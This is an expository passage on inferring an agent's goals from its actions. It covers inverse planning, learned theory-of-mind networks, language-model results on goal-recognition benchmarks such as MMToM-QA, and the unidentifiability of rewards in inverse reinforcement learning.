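| Condition | What the agent's moves are like |
|---|---|
| Bottom-up friendly | Completing the latest partial word is enough to find the goal |
| Irrational alternatives | Some natural completions would make the agent's moves wasteful, as with "pink" |
| Garden paths | The first moves suggest a word but are really preparation for a different one |
| Uncommon words | The goal is a long or rare word, such as "banish" or "chump" |

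The researchers compared people's answers with those of the word-completer on its own, open-ended SIPS, and an exact method that scored every possible word. They measured how much two sets of probabilities overlap, from 0 to 1. If one observer is split evenly between "take" and "fake" and another between "take" and "make", the overlap is 0.33. A correlation would have been misleading because two observers who both ignore hundreds of words would look similar even if they disagreed about the rest.

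Open-ended SIPS had an overlap of 0.33 to 0.36 with people, depending on how many goals it kept, compared with 0.31 for exact inference and 0.30 to 0.32 for guessing alone. Two random halves of the participants had an overlap of 0.44 with each other, so the best model still missed a good deal of what people had in common.

These differences are small, and the researchers chose the program's settings to match people as closely as possible. The fit also depended on how the program proposed words. A cruder version that completed any tower on the table, instead of the latest one, had an overlap of only 0.29 to 0.32.

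When natural completions were irrational, both people and open-ended SIPS were much more accurate than the word-completer. In one scenario, the agent put M on F, which made "make" and "fake" less likely than "take". People and both methods that used inverse planning made this inference, but the word-completer did not. This is good evidence that people consider whether a goal would make the agent's actions sensible.

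People make *garden-path errors*, in which early evidence leads an observer to a plausible but wrong interpretation that then persists. These errors are evidence that people don't consider every possible word. In one scenario, people and open-ended SIPS both still favoured "atom" and "custom" at the eighth step because of the misleading first moves. Exact inference is less prone to this error because it keeps every word as a candidate. People held on to their early guesses even longer than open-ended SIPS did when it kept many goals. The program proposes new goals after every move, whereas people may look for new ones only when the old ones seem to be failing.

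An observer can consider only a few goals without losing accuracy. The table shows the average probability each method assigned to the true word with the faster of two planner settings.

| Method | Seconds per move | Probability of the true word |
|---|---|---|
| Exact inference | 7.31 | 0.153 |
| Open-ended SIPS, keeping 2 goals | 0.08 | 0.177 |
| Open-ended SIPS, keeping 50 goals | 0.95 | 0.178 |
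| Word-completer alone, 2 guesses | 0.0004 | 0.145 |

Keeping 50 goals instead of 2 didn't improve the average, but it made single runs much more reliable. Surprisingly, an approximation did better than the exact method, probably because these agents usually added to a partly finished word, so a bias towards completing the latest tower helped.

### Goals written as programs

Goals in Block Words are all single words, so letter statistics are enough to propose them. In *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati et al., 2025), a robot system has to propose goals with ordered steps and constraints, such as putting fruit in a bowl and then standing the utensils upright in a cup. A *vision-language model*, which takes both images and text as input, writes each candidate goal as a short Python program, and a planner then scores the programs.

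The method runs in rounds, usually three:

1. The model receives the demonstrations and a description of the scene, and writes several programs.
2. The system checks whether each demonstration achieved the goal that the program describes. If one did not, the program gets a likelihood of zero.
3. The planner scores the remaining programs on strategy, execution and specificity.
4. The model receives the scores, along with notes on what went wrong, and writes improved programs.

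After the last round, the system uses the highest-scoring program to plan in a new scene. In one tidying task, an early program put the utensils away before the other items, and the planner's feedback showed that the demonstration had used the opposite order. The model later added a condition to a better program, requiring the utensils to stay upright.

*Strategy* measures how sensible the demonstrator's plan was compared with other plans for the same goal. The planner gives better scores to plans that can succeed in many low-cost ways than to plans that depend on one lucky movement. Suppose it samples ten attempts at each of two plans. All ten attempts at the first plan succeed, each at a cost of 5, while only one attempt at the second succeeds, at a cost of 3. A plan's score is −log of the average of exp(−cost), with β set to 1 and each failure adding zero to the average. The first plan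 scores 5 and the second 5.3. Lower scores are better, so the first plan ranks higher even though the second plan's one success had a lower cost.

*Execution* measures how costly the demonstrator's own movements were compared with other ways of carrying out the same plan.

The planner estimates *specificity*, the term that rewards demanding goals, by adding one requirement at a time. In the mug example, only one in 200 ways of putting the mug down met every requirement, so a sample of 100 would contain no such case about 60% of the time. The planner can much more easily estimate the fraction that reach the coaster (one in ten), and then the fraction of those that keep the mug upright (one in twenty).

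### Results from one and three demonstrations

Zandonati and colleagues first tested the method on 35 tasks in which an agent slides shapes around a flat surface. Twenty-five are mainly spatial, such as moving all the red objects to the bottom-left corner. The other ten require counting, ordering or conditions. In one, the goal is to move the circles to the top right if the scene contains a triangle, and the boxes if it doesn't. The table shows how often a plan made from the inferred program achieved the true goal in a new scene. The comparison method used the same vision-language model and let it revise its answers, but without the planner's scores.

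| Tasks | Demonstrations | Full method | Without the planner's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 1 | 30.4% | 18.7% |
| Spatial | 3 | 58.9% | 22.4% |
| Counting, ordering or conditions | 3 | 24.0% | 14.5% |

These tasks are hard for people too. The instructions to human participants described a video in which a blue box moves out of the top-right corner and a red circle takes its place, and listed ten possible explanations, including "Move the circles to the top-right-corner" and a rule that applies only if there is a blue box. Twenty-three people gave usable answers, and their performance was far from perfect. The system matched their performance when it could offer its five best programs instead of one, so the right goal was often among its candidates but ranked too low.

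On a real robot arm, the method succeeded in 42% of new scenes after one demonstration and 57% after three. Zandonati and colleagues report gains of 34 and 28 percentage points over planning with a vision-language model. The gain depends on the comparison. On the spatial tasks, it was 12 points after one demonstration and 36 after three. On the robot, removing the planner's scores reduced success after three demonstrations from 57% to 10%.

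The evaluation covered only four robot tasks. The system inferred the right program for the same three whether it had one demonstration or three, so the extra demonstrations mainly improved details. The success rates also count successful plans even if the robot missed or dropped an object while carrying them out, which sometimes happened.

The check in step 2 causes a more basic failure. If a person holds a mug over a coaster but puts it down somewhere else, the system assigns zero probability to the goal of putting it on the coaster. It can handle someone who puts the mug in the wrong place and then corrects the mistake. But it could not infer the goal from three failed attempts to pull a dumbbell apart, which were enough for 18-month-olds in Meltzoff's experiment.

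### Does the prior do all the work?

On the spatial tasks, the language model's knowledge of likely goals was evidently not enough to make good use of additional demonstrations. After one demonstration, the model without the planner's scores already achieved more than half of the full method's success rate. This gives some support to the idea that the model simply recognises a familiar chore and uses the trajectory to confirm its guess. But two more demonstrations raised its success rate by less than four percentage points, while the full method's nearly doubled.

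A more direct test varies how much of a trajectory the observer sees. In *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026) gave language models the rules of a planning problem, its starting state, a list of possible goals and part of a trajectory. The problems involved lettered blocks, a campus, deliveries and dockyard robots, and had about 14 possible goals on average. If a model relies only on its prior, its accuracy should stay the same as it sees more actions.

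The models were compared with a method that uses *landmarks*, which are actions that any plan for a goal must include. The method scores each goal by the share of its landmarks that the agent has already performed.

| Observer | Accuracy with 10% of actions | Accuracy with all actions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 47% | 79% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 67% | 97% |
| Landmarks | 45% | 99% |

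A fourth model, Qwen 3.5-9B, often failed to give a usable answer.

Gusmão and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o stays anchored to its prior. Its written explanations often contradicted the scores it had just given, which supports the view that it was not using the evidence properly. However, an answer counted as correct if the true goal was among those tied for first place, and GPT-4o narrowed its answer from about four goals when given a tenth of the actions to fewer than two when given them all. It did so without losing accuracy, so the actions must have had some influence. The landmark method also scored 45% with a tenth of the actions, even though it uses no information about which goals are common, so a score at that level is not evidence of a good prior.

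The other two models' conclusions depended heavily on the trajectory, but this doesn't mean they use inverse planning. GPT-OSS usually worked out the state that the observed actions would produce and checked which goal it matched. That works well when every action is visible, because the goals are conditions on the final state. When actions were missing, GPT-OSS sometimes mistook an intermediate state for the final one. GPT-OSS also generated about ten times as much text per problem as GPT-4o, so longer reasoning may explain part of its advantage.

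The sceptic's description therefore fits some observers much better than others. But even an ideal observer sometimes has to rely on its prior, as with the bowl that was on the counter all along, and its inference then depends on how good that prior is.

The prior that best matched people in Block Words was a flattened version of word frequencies in ordinary text. With the usual method of flattening, a word 10,000 times as common as another became only ten times as probable. The raw frequencies matched people poorly, even when the program could consider more words. People apparently expect rarer words in a word game than in conversation. Similarly, an observer in a kitchen needs to know what people want there, which may differ from what they most often write about.

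Using one language model for every step is also risky. In *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025), a model proposes hypotheses about what an agent likes, lists actions the agent could take and estimates how likely each action is under each hypothesis. In one example, Carol is planning a surprise party for Alice and works out which food Alice likes from what Alice does. This method can handle situations for which nobody has written a planner. But if the model is wrong about how people with a certain taste behave, the same error may affect both the hypotheses it proposes and how it scores them.

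### When the true goal is unusual or missing

In the Block Words scenario with the goal "chump", the agent's moves also fitted "jump" and "hump". Most people did not think of "chump" until the twelfth and last step. Open-ended SIPS, which kept two candidate goals, largely failed in the same way. Exact inference gave "chump" a substantial probability by the tenth step, even though its prior also treated the word as rare. Enough evidence can overcome a low prior, but only if the goal is among the candidates.

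An observer with a fixed list of candidate goals can't recover in this way. *GRAIL* acknowledges this limitation. It trains a separate program to imitate agents with each goal, so adding a goal requires more training.

Helping someone is also harder without a list of their possible goals. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) simulates a person cooking one of 30 recipes with a robot. The person first states preferences such as "sweet" and "breakfast". The program combines these statements with the person's actions, and a language model proposes possible dishes. The robot caused 1.92 unnecessary steps per meal when it had the list of recipes, compared with 4.90 when it had to generate the possible dishes itself.

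Without the list, the program's first guess was right 57.5% of the time, compared with 49.8% for a method that used only actions. Accuracy rose to between 75% and 79% when the robot could ask questions. The dishes were ordinary, such as pasta, salad and porridge, and a language model can easily generate them, so these results are weak evidence of how well the program would infer unusual goals.

If the agent's goal is missing from the list, the observer can become confident in a goal that explains the actions badly, because Bayes' rule makes the posteriors of the listed goals add up to 1. For example, if the list has two goals with equal priors, and the actions have a probability of one in a thousand under the first and one in ten thousand under the second, the first goal has a posterior of 0.91.

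Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, propose a way to detect when the person's goal is missing from the robot's list of candidates. In their example, a person pushes a robot's arm down to keep a cup close to the table, but the robot cannot represent a preference about distance from the table. The robot infers β together with the goal instead of using a value fixed in advance. If β comes out low for every goal on the list, either the person is acting almost at random or the list is missing their goal.

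Suppose an agent makes three choices, each between two actions whose costs differ by 2, and each time takes the action that is worse for all the listed goals. The probability of this is about six in a million if β is 2 and one in eight if β is 0, so the evidence favours the lower value by more than 20,000 to 1. The fixed-goal model in the maze experiments needed a low β for a similar reason, because it had no hypothesis in which the agent changed its mind.

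*Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that infers a person's goal from conversation. For each candidate goal, a language model plays a person with that goal, and the program measures how likely that person would be to say what the real person said. The program also considers an "Unspecified Goal", for which the model plays a person with no stated goal. If this hypothesis fits best, the program proposes new goals. This should happen, for example, when someone asks for "something refreshing" and the only candidates are cocoa and noodles.

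In a multiple-choice test, adding this hypothesis lowered accuracy only slightly, from 94.4% to 93.2%. The right answer was always on the list, so the test could not show whether the hypothesis detects missing goals. In a simulated shopping task, human judges found no significant difference between the full program and one that acted on the conversation without tracking goals.

Both alarms work only when the listed goals explain the evidence badly. Bobu and colleagues point out that a person may want something that isn't on the list while acting in a way that a listed goal explains fairly well. The robot will then mistake the small mismatch for ordinary error. A longer list makes this more likely, because it offers more ways to explain any one action. They think only much more input from the person can solve this problem, because each input may fit some listed goal, but eventually no single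 goal will fit them all.

An observer of the woman in the kitchen could easily make this mistake. When the only candidate goals were the plate on the table and the bowl on the counter, the plate goal had a posterior of 0.99 and explained her actions well, so neither warning sign would have appeared. But she may have wanted to empty the shelf to dust it. Suppose that with this goal she would move the bowl with probability 0.9, take the plate with probability 0.9, and put the plate on the table with probability 0.2. If all three goals have equal priors, the posterior for the plate goal falls to 0.81 and the posterior for dusting is 0.18.

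## Observers that learn to recognise goals

Planner-based methods do most of their computation after the agent has acted. The alternative is to train a neural network on many trajectories in advance so that it maps a new one directly to a goal, as Watch-And-Help did.

### Training instead of planning

During training, the network reads a trajectory and assigns a probability to every possible goal. If it assigns probability p to the true goal, its error is −log p, and training adjusts the network to make the average error small. Suppose that, of every 100 trajectories the network cannot tell apart, 70 came from agents with goal A and 30 from agents with goal B. The average error is smallest if the network assigns 0.7 to A and 0.3 to B. These are the posteriors that Bayes' rule gives for an agent drawn from the training population.

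Nobody has to specify the penalty for each action or how often agents err, because the examples already reflect both. Researchers call this *amortised* inference because they do the computation once, in training, and reuse the result for every later inference.

The network's prior comes from its training population, which is a drawback when the network is used elsewhere. In the kitchen example, where the bowl blocked the plate, the evidence favoured the larger goal (which included having the bowl on the counter) by four to one. If a network learned from homes where one person in ten has the larger goal, it should give that goal a probability of about 0.31. In a bakery where half the people have it, the correct probability is 0.8, but the network will still output 0.31. An observer with a separate prior and likelihood only needs a new prior to adapt to the bakery.

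Goals with several predicates carry a related risk, which appeared in the Watch-And-Help network when goals combined two activities. If nearly everyone in the training data who wanted plates on the table also wanted forks there, the network can reduce its error by treating plates as evidence of forks. It may then infer that someone who is putting plates on the table only to polish them also wants forks there.

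Large networks can also be slow. When Gusmão and colleagues gave language models every action in a planning problem, GPT-5.4 took about 15 seconds per problem and GPT-OSS-20B, running on the researchers' own machine, took 98 seconds. The landmark method, which involves no training, took 2.5 seconds.

### What one past trajectory reveals

*Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues, 2018) introduced the learning approach with a network named ToMnet. The network receives an agent's behaviour in one or more past episodes, but never its rewards, and predicts what the same agent will do in a new grid world. One part of the network summarises the agent's past trajectories as a list of numbers. Another summarises the current episode so far, and a third combines both summaries with the current scene to predict the agent's next action and which object the agent will end up taking.

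In the experiments on goals, each maze was an 11-by-11 grid containing four objects, and taking any object ended the episode. Each agent strongly preferred one object, received a penalty of 0.01 for every move and planned optimally. Given one complete trajectory, ToMnet made predictions for a new maze that broadly matched what the agent did, though Rabinowitz and colleagues show this with examples rather than a score.

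They then raised the penalty for moving to 0.5 for a fifth of the agents, so those agents generally went to the nearest object. If an agent had travelled to a distant object instead of a nearer one, ToMnet predicted that it would seek the same object from anywhere in the new maze. If the agent had taken the nearest object, ToMnet mostly predicted that it would take whichever object was close.

Bayes' rule supports both predictions. An ordinary agent's favourite is the nearest of the four objects about one time in four, while an agent with a high cost of moving takes the nearest almost every time. After one trip to the nearest object, the probability that the agent has a high cost of moving is 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25), or 0.5. After one trip to a distant object, it is close to zero. In both cases the observer knows what the agent was after on that trip, but not whether it will want the same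 thing next time.

Learning from examples can also reveal patterns that nobody thought to put in a model. In a later experiment, ToMnet separated one group of agents into two clusters. This led Rabinowitz and colleagues to discover that some of the agents explored by following the wall on their right and others by following the wall on their left.

ToMnet's predictions depended on the population of agents it was trained on. When agents chose actions at random, each with its own fixed probabilities, ToMnet came close to the best possible Bayesian predictions for the training population. Its predictions were less accurate for agents from other populations. Training on a mixture of two populations helped, because ToMnet's predictions then took both into account.

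### Predicting predicates and destinations

Each of ToMnet's agents had one object as its goal, whereas a household goal can have several predicates. In *GOALNET*, Sharma, Gupta and colleagues (2022) trained a network on human demonstrations to predict conjunctions of predicates. The trained network takes as input an instruction, such as "fill water in mug", and the current state, rather than an observed trajectory. It predicts one predicate to make true and one to make false. A planner carries these out, and the process repeats until the network predicts no more predicates.

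For the mug, the network predicted that the robot should be holding it and be near the sink, that the mug should be on the sink, and that the tap should be on. Several of these conditions are only means to the goal. The network learned to predict them because its training examples included everything that changed at each step of a demonstration. With a full planner in the training process, the system reached the goal for 56% of test instructions, compared with 37% for an earlier method that relied on handwritten rules and features.

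*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) returns to watching an agent move. Each simulated pedestrian walks to one of 24 places in six categories, such as places to eat or attend a class. The pedestrian has lasting preferences and may wrongly believe that up to five places are closed. The table shows how often several observers named the right destination. A random guess would be right about 4% of the time.

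| Observer | Half the path seen | 90% seen | Whole path seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network given the path alone | 28.0% | 51.5% | 44.4% |
| Network also given the agent's other trips | 31.5% | 47.2% | 45.8% |
| The same, also trained to estimate preferences and beliefs | 31.5% | 48.8% | 47.9% |
| The same, but naming the destination from those estimates and the path | 36.3% | 58.5% | 55.6% |
| Inverse planning with a prior based on other trips | 34.8% | 67.7% | 93.1% |

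When the whole path is visible, access to other trips accounts for only about one point of the rise from 44% to 56%. Most of the gain came when the network had to name the destination from the current path and its estimates of the agent's preferences and beliefs. This may be because short estimates leave less room to memorise the 15 agents in the training data. The advantage was at least as large with new agents, at 57% compared with 43% for the network that had the other trips but was not trained on preferences and beliefs. Preferences seem to matter more than beliefs, because leaving out the beliefs changed accuracy by less than one point.

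The scores for the whole path reflect the networks' design more than how much a path reveals. The last point on the path is the destination, so an observer could identify the goal from that point alone. The networks average over every step, which reduces the weight of the last one, and all four became less accurate when their input included the final tenth of the path. The inverse planner also had an advantage because it assumes that agents take nearly the shortest route, which these agents did. Halfway along the path, where the prior matters more, the best network did slightly better than the planner.

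Separate estimates of preferences and beliefs also let researchers predict what an agent would do if either were different. When Doering and colleagues replaced the estimated preferences with a preference for another category, the probability of destinations in that category rose by 13 to 34 percentage points on average. When they set the agent's beliefs so that it thought its destination was closed, that destination's probability fell by only about two points, so the network relied much less on beliefs than on preferences. Training the network also required the true preferences and beliefs of every agent, which are available in a simulator but not in recordings of real people.

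### Learning without labelled goals

MindZero, the training method from the household tests, avoids this problem because it needs no labelled goals. Zhang and colleagues use a reward that is highest when the network's probabilities match the Bayesian posterior. If the network gives goal i a probability of qi, its reward is:

[the sum of qi × log(prior × likelihood of goal i)] − [the sum of qi × log qi]

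The first part rewards plausible goals that explain the actions, and the second favours spreading probability over several goals. Suppose the prior times the likelihood is 0.06 for one of two goals and 0.02 for the other.

| Probabilities the network gives | Reward |
|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | −2.81 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | −2.67 |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | −2.53 |

The best of the three answers is 0.75, which is what Bayes' rule gives (0.06 ÷ 0.08), and no other answer for these two goals scores higher.

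The network still depends on the source of its likelihoods and priors. In the household experiments, a language model estimated how likely the actions were under each goal. Goals with very different numbers of plates and forks received a low prior, which is sensible for most dinners but would make it harder to recognise that someone wanted six plates and two forks.

### A household test for language models

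General-purpose language models learn from a vast amount of text, much of it about people pursuing goals, so they may be able to infer goals without special training. *MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests this with 600 questions based on 134 videos of a simulated person looking for an object at home. The videos contain an average of 36 actions each. Each question comes with a clip, a written description of the home and the person's actions, and two possible answers. Half of the questions are about goals and half are about beliefs.

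In one example, Emily walks past a wine glass on a kitchen table, opens and closes a cabinet, and heads for another part of the kitchen. According to the text, there is a cupcake in the microwave. The question is whether she is looking for the cupcake or the wine glass, and the cupcake is the better answer because she has already walked past the glass without taking it. The goals are simpler than those in Watch-And-Help, since the person wants only one object, but the clip stops before the person finds it.

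Jin and colleagues tested 180 people on a sample of 120 questions. Participants answered 88.5% of the goal questions correctly with both video and text, 74.0% with text alone, and 64.6% with video alone. GPT-4V, a leading model at the time, scored 34.7% with both, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

The researchers' own method, BIP-ALM, uses a language model inside inverse planning:

1. It turns the video and text into predicates, such as IN(apple, fridge), and a list of actions.
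2. It keeps track of where the person might think each object is, given what they have seen.
3. For each of the two possible goals, a language model estimates the probability of every action.
4. The method multiplies these probabilities and chooses the goal that explains the actions better.

Suppose the language model gives Emily's walk past the table a probability of 0.05 if she wants the wine glass and 0.6 if she wants the cupcake (both numbers are invented). That one action favours the cupcake by 12 to 1. The language model replaces the planner, so nobody has to compute a plan for each goal. Jin and colleagues trained small language models for this step on 1,000 simulated videos, and the better version answered 73.3% of the goal questions correctly.

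### Larger models and better likelihoods

A larger language model encodes more knowledge of everyday life, but training it on household behaviour takes a lot of compute. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues therefore train a small model and transfer the effect of the training to a large one (*Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning*, 2025). For each action, they divide the probability the small model assigns after training by the probability it assigned before, then multiply the large model's probability by the result.

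For example, suppose the large model gives a probability of 0.4 to opening a cabinet and 0.6 to walking to the sofa. Training has raised the small model's probability for the cabinet from 0.2 to 0.4 and lowered its probability for the sofa from 0.8 to 0.6. Multiplying the large model's probabilities by the same ratios gives 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. These become 0.64 and 0.36 when scaled to add up to 1.

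With both video and text, this method answered 76.9% of the goal questions correctly. Training the language model improved accuracy more than using a larger one. When a Llama model with 8 billion parameters supplied the likelihoods, accuracy was 51% before training and 69% after. With a 405-billion-parameter Llama model that did not receive this training, accuracy was 60%.

The table gives the scores for each type of goal question when video and text were both available.

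| What has happened when the clip stops | People | GPT-4V (2024) | BIP-ALM (2024) | Larger Bayesian planner (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person is walking to a container that holds the right object | 90.0% | 56.0% | 62.7% | 73.4% |
| The same, but the question says the person doesn't think one of the two objects is in there | 91.7% | 26.7% | 77.3% | 80.0% |
| The person has opened a container and closed it without taking anything | 83.3% | 4.0% | 72.0% | 75.5% |
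| The person is heading towards a distant place that holds the right object | 88.9% | 52.0% | 80.0% | 78.7% |

The researchers also tested two models built for extended reasoning, giving them only the text. DeepSeek-R1 scored 51.4% on the goal questions and OpenAI's o3-mini scored 46.8%, both close to chance. The researchers' own method scored 72.9%, nearly as high as people given the same text.

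*AutoToM*, whose household helper appeared earlier, automates another step, choosing which mental states and moments matter for the question before applying Bayes' rule. Zhang and colleagues' program starts with the latest moment and a few variables. It adds another mental state, such as a belief, only if this makes the model more useful for answering the question. If the result is still not good enough, the program includes the previous moment and tries again.

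This saves computation when the latest action is enough to identify the goal, but the program could stop before it reaches an earlier action that is evidence against that goal, such as walking past a wine glass. Even so, the method scores 83.0% on MMToM-QA across goal and belief questions, compared with 82.5% for people given only the text (Yi, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*).

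### Reasoning about the agent or matching a pattern

Someone who opens a container, looks inside and closes it again probably doesn't want anything in it. GPT-4V answered 56% of questions correctly when the trajectory ended before the person opened the container, and 4% when it ended after.

GPT-4V's 96% error rate is too high to be the result of guessing. Jin and colleagues suggest that the model assumed the goal must be something inside the container the person had opened. This assumption is often useful, but it leaves out what the person learned by looking. Without the small model's guidance, the 405-billion-parameter Llama model made a similar mistake, and its score fell from 73% to 21% between the same two types of question. With the guidance, the drop disappeared.

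However, a high score on these questions doesn't require much reasoning about the person either. In both types, the right answer is an object the person has not yet seen, and the wrong answer is one they have seen and left. An observer could get every question right by always choosing the unseen object.

Yi and colleagues argue instead that language models score low mostly because they lose track of events, not because they fail to work out what a person wants. To test this, they had a language model translate each story into a starting state and a list of actions. An ordinary program then carried out the actions one at a time, rejected any that were impossible and recorded the state after each. The language model was given this record when it answered the question.

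| Language model | Goal questions, story alone | Goal questions, with the record of states |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 42.0% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4o | 43.5% | 85.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51.5% | 89.0% |

The two stronger models rose from near or below chance to well above the 74.0% that people reached with the text alone. Across all MMToM-QA questions, GPT-4o scored 77.4% with the translated actions but not the checked states, and 88.3% with both. So both the translation and the tracking helped.

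The gains are good evidence that bookkeeping was a large part of the difficulty, but weaker evidence that the models can reason about goals. The record also notes which objects each person has seen, so a model can usually be right by choosing the unseen object, without considering what a person with each goal would do.

Some of the remaining mistakes were clearly in reasoning about the person. Yi and colleagues examined 40 of GPT-4o's errors on MMToM-QA and a similar test with several people. In 27 of them, the model reasoned incorrectly from a correct record. In one of these, Karen opened a microwave, saw some chips and left them there, and the model concluded that she had been looking for chips.

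Changing the setting is another way to look for memorised patterns. Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues moved their test from the apartment to five new settings, including outer space, ancient Egypt and a medieval castle. Their best system, trained only on apartments, scored 75% to 76% on the goal questions in the new settings, compared with 77% in the apartment, so it did not depend on familiar furniture. But choosing the unseen object works equally well in all these settings, so this test can't rule out shortcuts of that kind.

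Longer sequences of actions make shortcuts less useful, because the observer has to combine more evidence. Gusmão and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 on planning problems in which it was given every action. It was right on 96% of the delivery problems, which had about 22 actions, but on only 54% of the problems with dockyard robots, which had about 52. The much smaller GPT-OSS-20B was right on 93% of the dockyard problems, so some language models can handle sequences of that length. Gusmão and colleagues also found that the models' answers were biased by the order in which the goals were listed.

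Familiar names for objects and actions may also help a model. Gusmão and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models became much worse at planning when researchers disguised these names. Gusmão's team kept the usual names in their own problems, so the scores don't show how much the models relied on them.

Animations of moving shapes contain no names or household routines. *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading models on animations of triangles that psychologists use with people. In some clips the triangles drift at random, in others they pursue simple goals, and in others they seem to respond to each other's thoughts, as when one coaxes the other. The models came close to typical adults on the random and goal-directed clips. On the third kind, they attributed too little intention, and their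 average was more than three times closer to that of a group of autistic adults than to that of typical adults. The paper presents this as a comparison of groups, not a diagnosis of any model.

The same models also did a task in which a person asks for an object but can't see everything on the shelves. To identify the object, the observer has to rule out those the person can't see. Without step-by-step reasoning, the models failed to do this on 78% of trials, an error more typical of children than of adults. Step-by-step reasoning helped several of them. None of the nine models was closest to typical adults on both tasks, so a model's success at one way of inferring a person's intentions was a poor predictor of its success at another.

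## What one demonstration leaves open and what more evidence adds

Some uncertainty about the agent's goal remains however well an observer reasons, because different goals can require exactly the same actions. Most of the mathematics of this problem comes from *inverse reinforcement learning*, the study of how to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour.

### Many rewards for one behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which rewards would make a given behavior optimal. In the basic version, the observer knows how the world responds to every action and what the agent would do in every state, which is far more than one trajectory shows. Even with this knowledge, the observer finds a large set of rewards that fit the agent's behavior.

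A reward fits if the agent could never gain by taking a different action once and then returning to its usual behaviour. In symbols, the reward R must satisfy this condition for every action a:

(Pπ − Pa)(I − γPπ)^−1 R ≥ 0

Pπ contains the probabilities of moving between states when the agent behaves as usual, and Pa contains those for taking action a. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and I is the identity matrix. If the reward R is zero everywhere, the left side is zero and the condition holds whatever the agent does, because no action earns more reward than another.

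Suppose a woman can move a plate between the shelf and the counter, or between the counter and the table, but not directly from the shelf to the table. She moves it to the counter, then to the table, and leaves it there. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, her behaviour is optimal under every reward listed in this table.

| Reward for shelf, counter, table | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | She wants the plate on the table |
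| 0, 0.5, 1 | She also likes it on the counter, but less |
| 0, −0.5, 1 | She dislikes it on the counter but puts up with that on the way |
| 0, 0, 0 | She doesn't care where it is |

Amin and Singh (2016) point out in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that some of this ambiguity is harmless. Rewards of 5, 5 and 7 represent the same preferences as 0, 0 and 1 on a different scale. A reward of zero everywhere also fits any behaviour, but anyone studying an agent's goals usually assumes it has some. The ambiguity that matters is about the counter. The plate has to cross it, so the woman would behave the same way whether she likes having the plate there, dislikes it or doesn't care.

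Assuming final-state goals and approximate rationality removes much of this ambiguity. A final-state goal gives a reward of 1 or 0, which fixes the units. It also can't represent a mild liking for the counter, although excluding that possibility is not evidence against it. Having no goal becomes a poor explanation too, because an agent choosing at random from ten actions at each step would produce the three actions in the original kitchen example with probability 0.001, compared with 0.729 under the goal of a plate on the table.

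The demonstration doesn't settle whether the woman wants the bowl on the counter. Moving the bowl there and the plate to the table is optimal whether she wants both results or only the plate on the table. Ng and Russell's condition establishes only that both goals fit her actions. A likelihood can also rank the goals, as in the earlier calculation that favoured wanting both results by four to one.

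Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. This rule selects one of the rewards that fit the behaviour, but it adds no evidence about which one the agent actually has.

### What the agent wants and how badly it plans

Any inference of a reward needs a model of how preferences lead to behaviour, according to AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023). Most methods assume that the agent is optimal, follows a softmax rule, or maximises reward plus a bonus for varying its actions.

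Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer could learn without such a model. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An agent's behaviour results from its reward together with its way of planning, which includes its biases and mistakes.
2. An observer sees only the behaviour. Suppose it has seen so much that it can predict what the agent would do in any state.
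3. For any reward whatever, some way of planning turns that reward into exactly this behaviour. For example, the agent might ignore its reward and always behave this way.
4. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward.

Watching the agent in more environments doesn't help, because the second step already gives the observer everything it could learn by watching.

One might reply that explanations like the one in step 3 are contrived, and that an observer should prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that some absurd explanations are very simple. Suppose a woman moves a plate to the table whenever she finds one on the shelf. Their constructions give four alternatives to the sensible explanation:

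| What she wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| Plates on the table (the sensible explanation) | She chooses actions that lead to what she wants |
| Nothing | She behaves this way whatever she wants |
| To perform exactly these actions | She does whatever is most rewarding at that moment |
| To avoid exactly these actions | She does whatever is least rewarding at that moment |
| Plates off the table | She chooses the actions that are worst for what she wants |

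The simplicity of an explanation is measured here by the length of the shortest computer program that can write it out. Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The explanations in which she wants nothing, or cares only about performing or avoiding these actions, add very little to that description. The explanation in which she wants plates off the table is about as long as the sensible one, because it differs only in reversing both the reward and the planning.

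For a real person, the sensible explanation is probably much longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify every bias precisely. In one experiment Armstrong and Mindermann cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's planning would have to include such details. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and the lengths depend on the programming language in which the explanations are written. The reversed explanation is harder to dismiss, since changing two signs takes very little code in any ordinary language.

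The softmax rule gives an exact example. The probability of an action depends on β multiplied by its cost, so reversing the sign of β and of every cost leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The original agent and the one with reversed signs therefore behave identically, and no trajectory, however long, could distinguish them. But a helper that inferred the wrong agent would work against the woman's goal, clearing the table every time she laid it.

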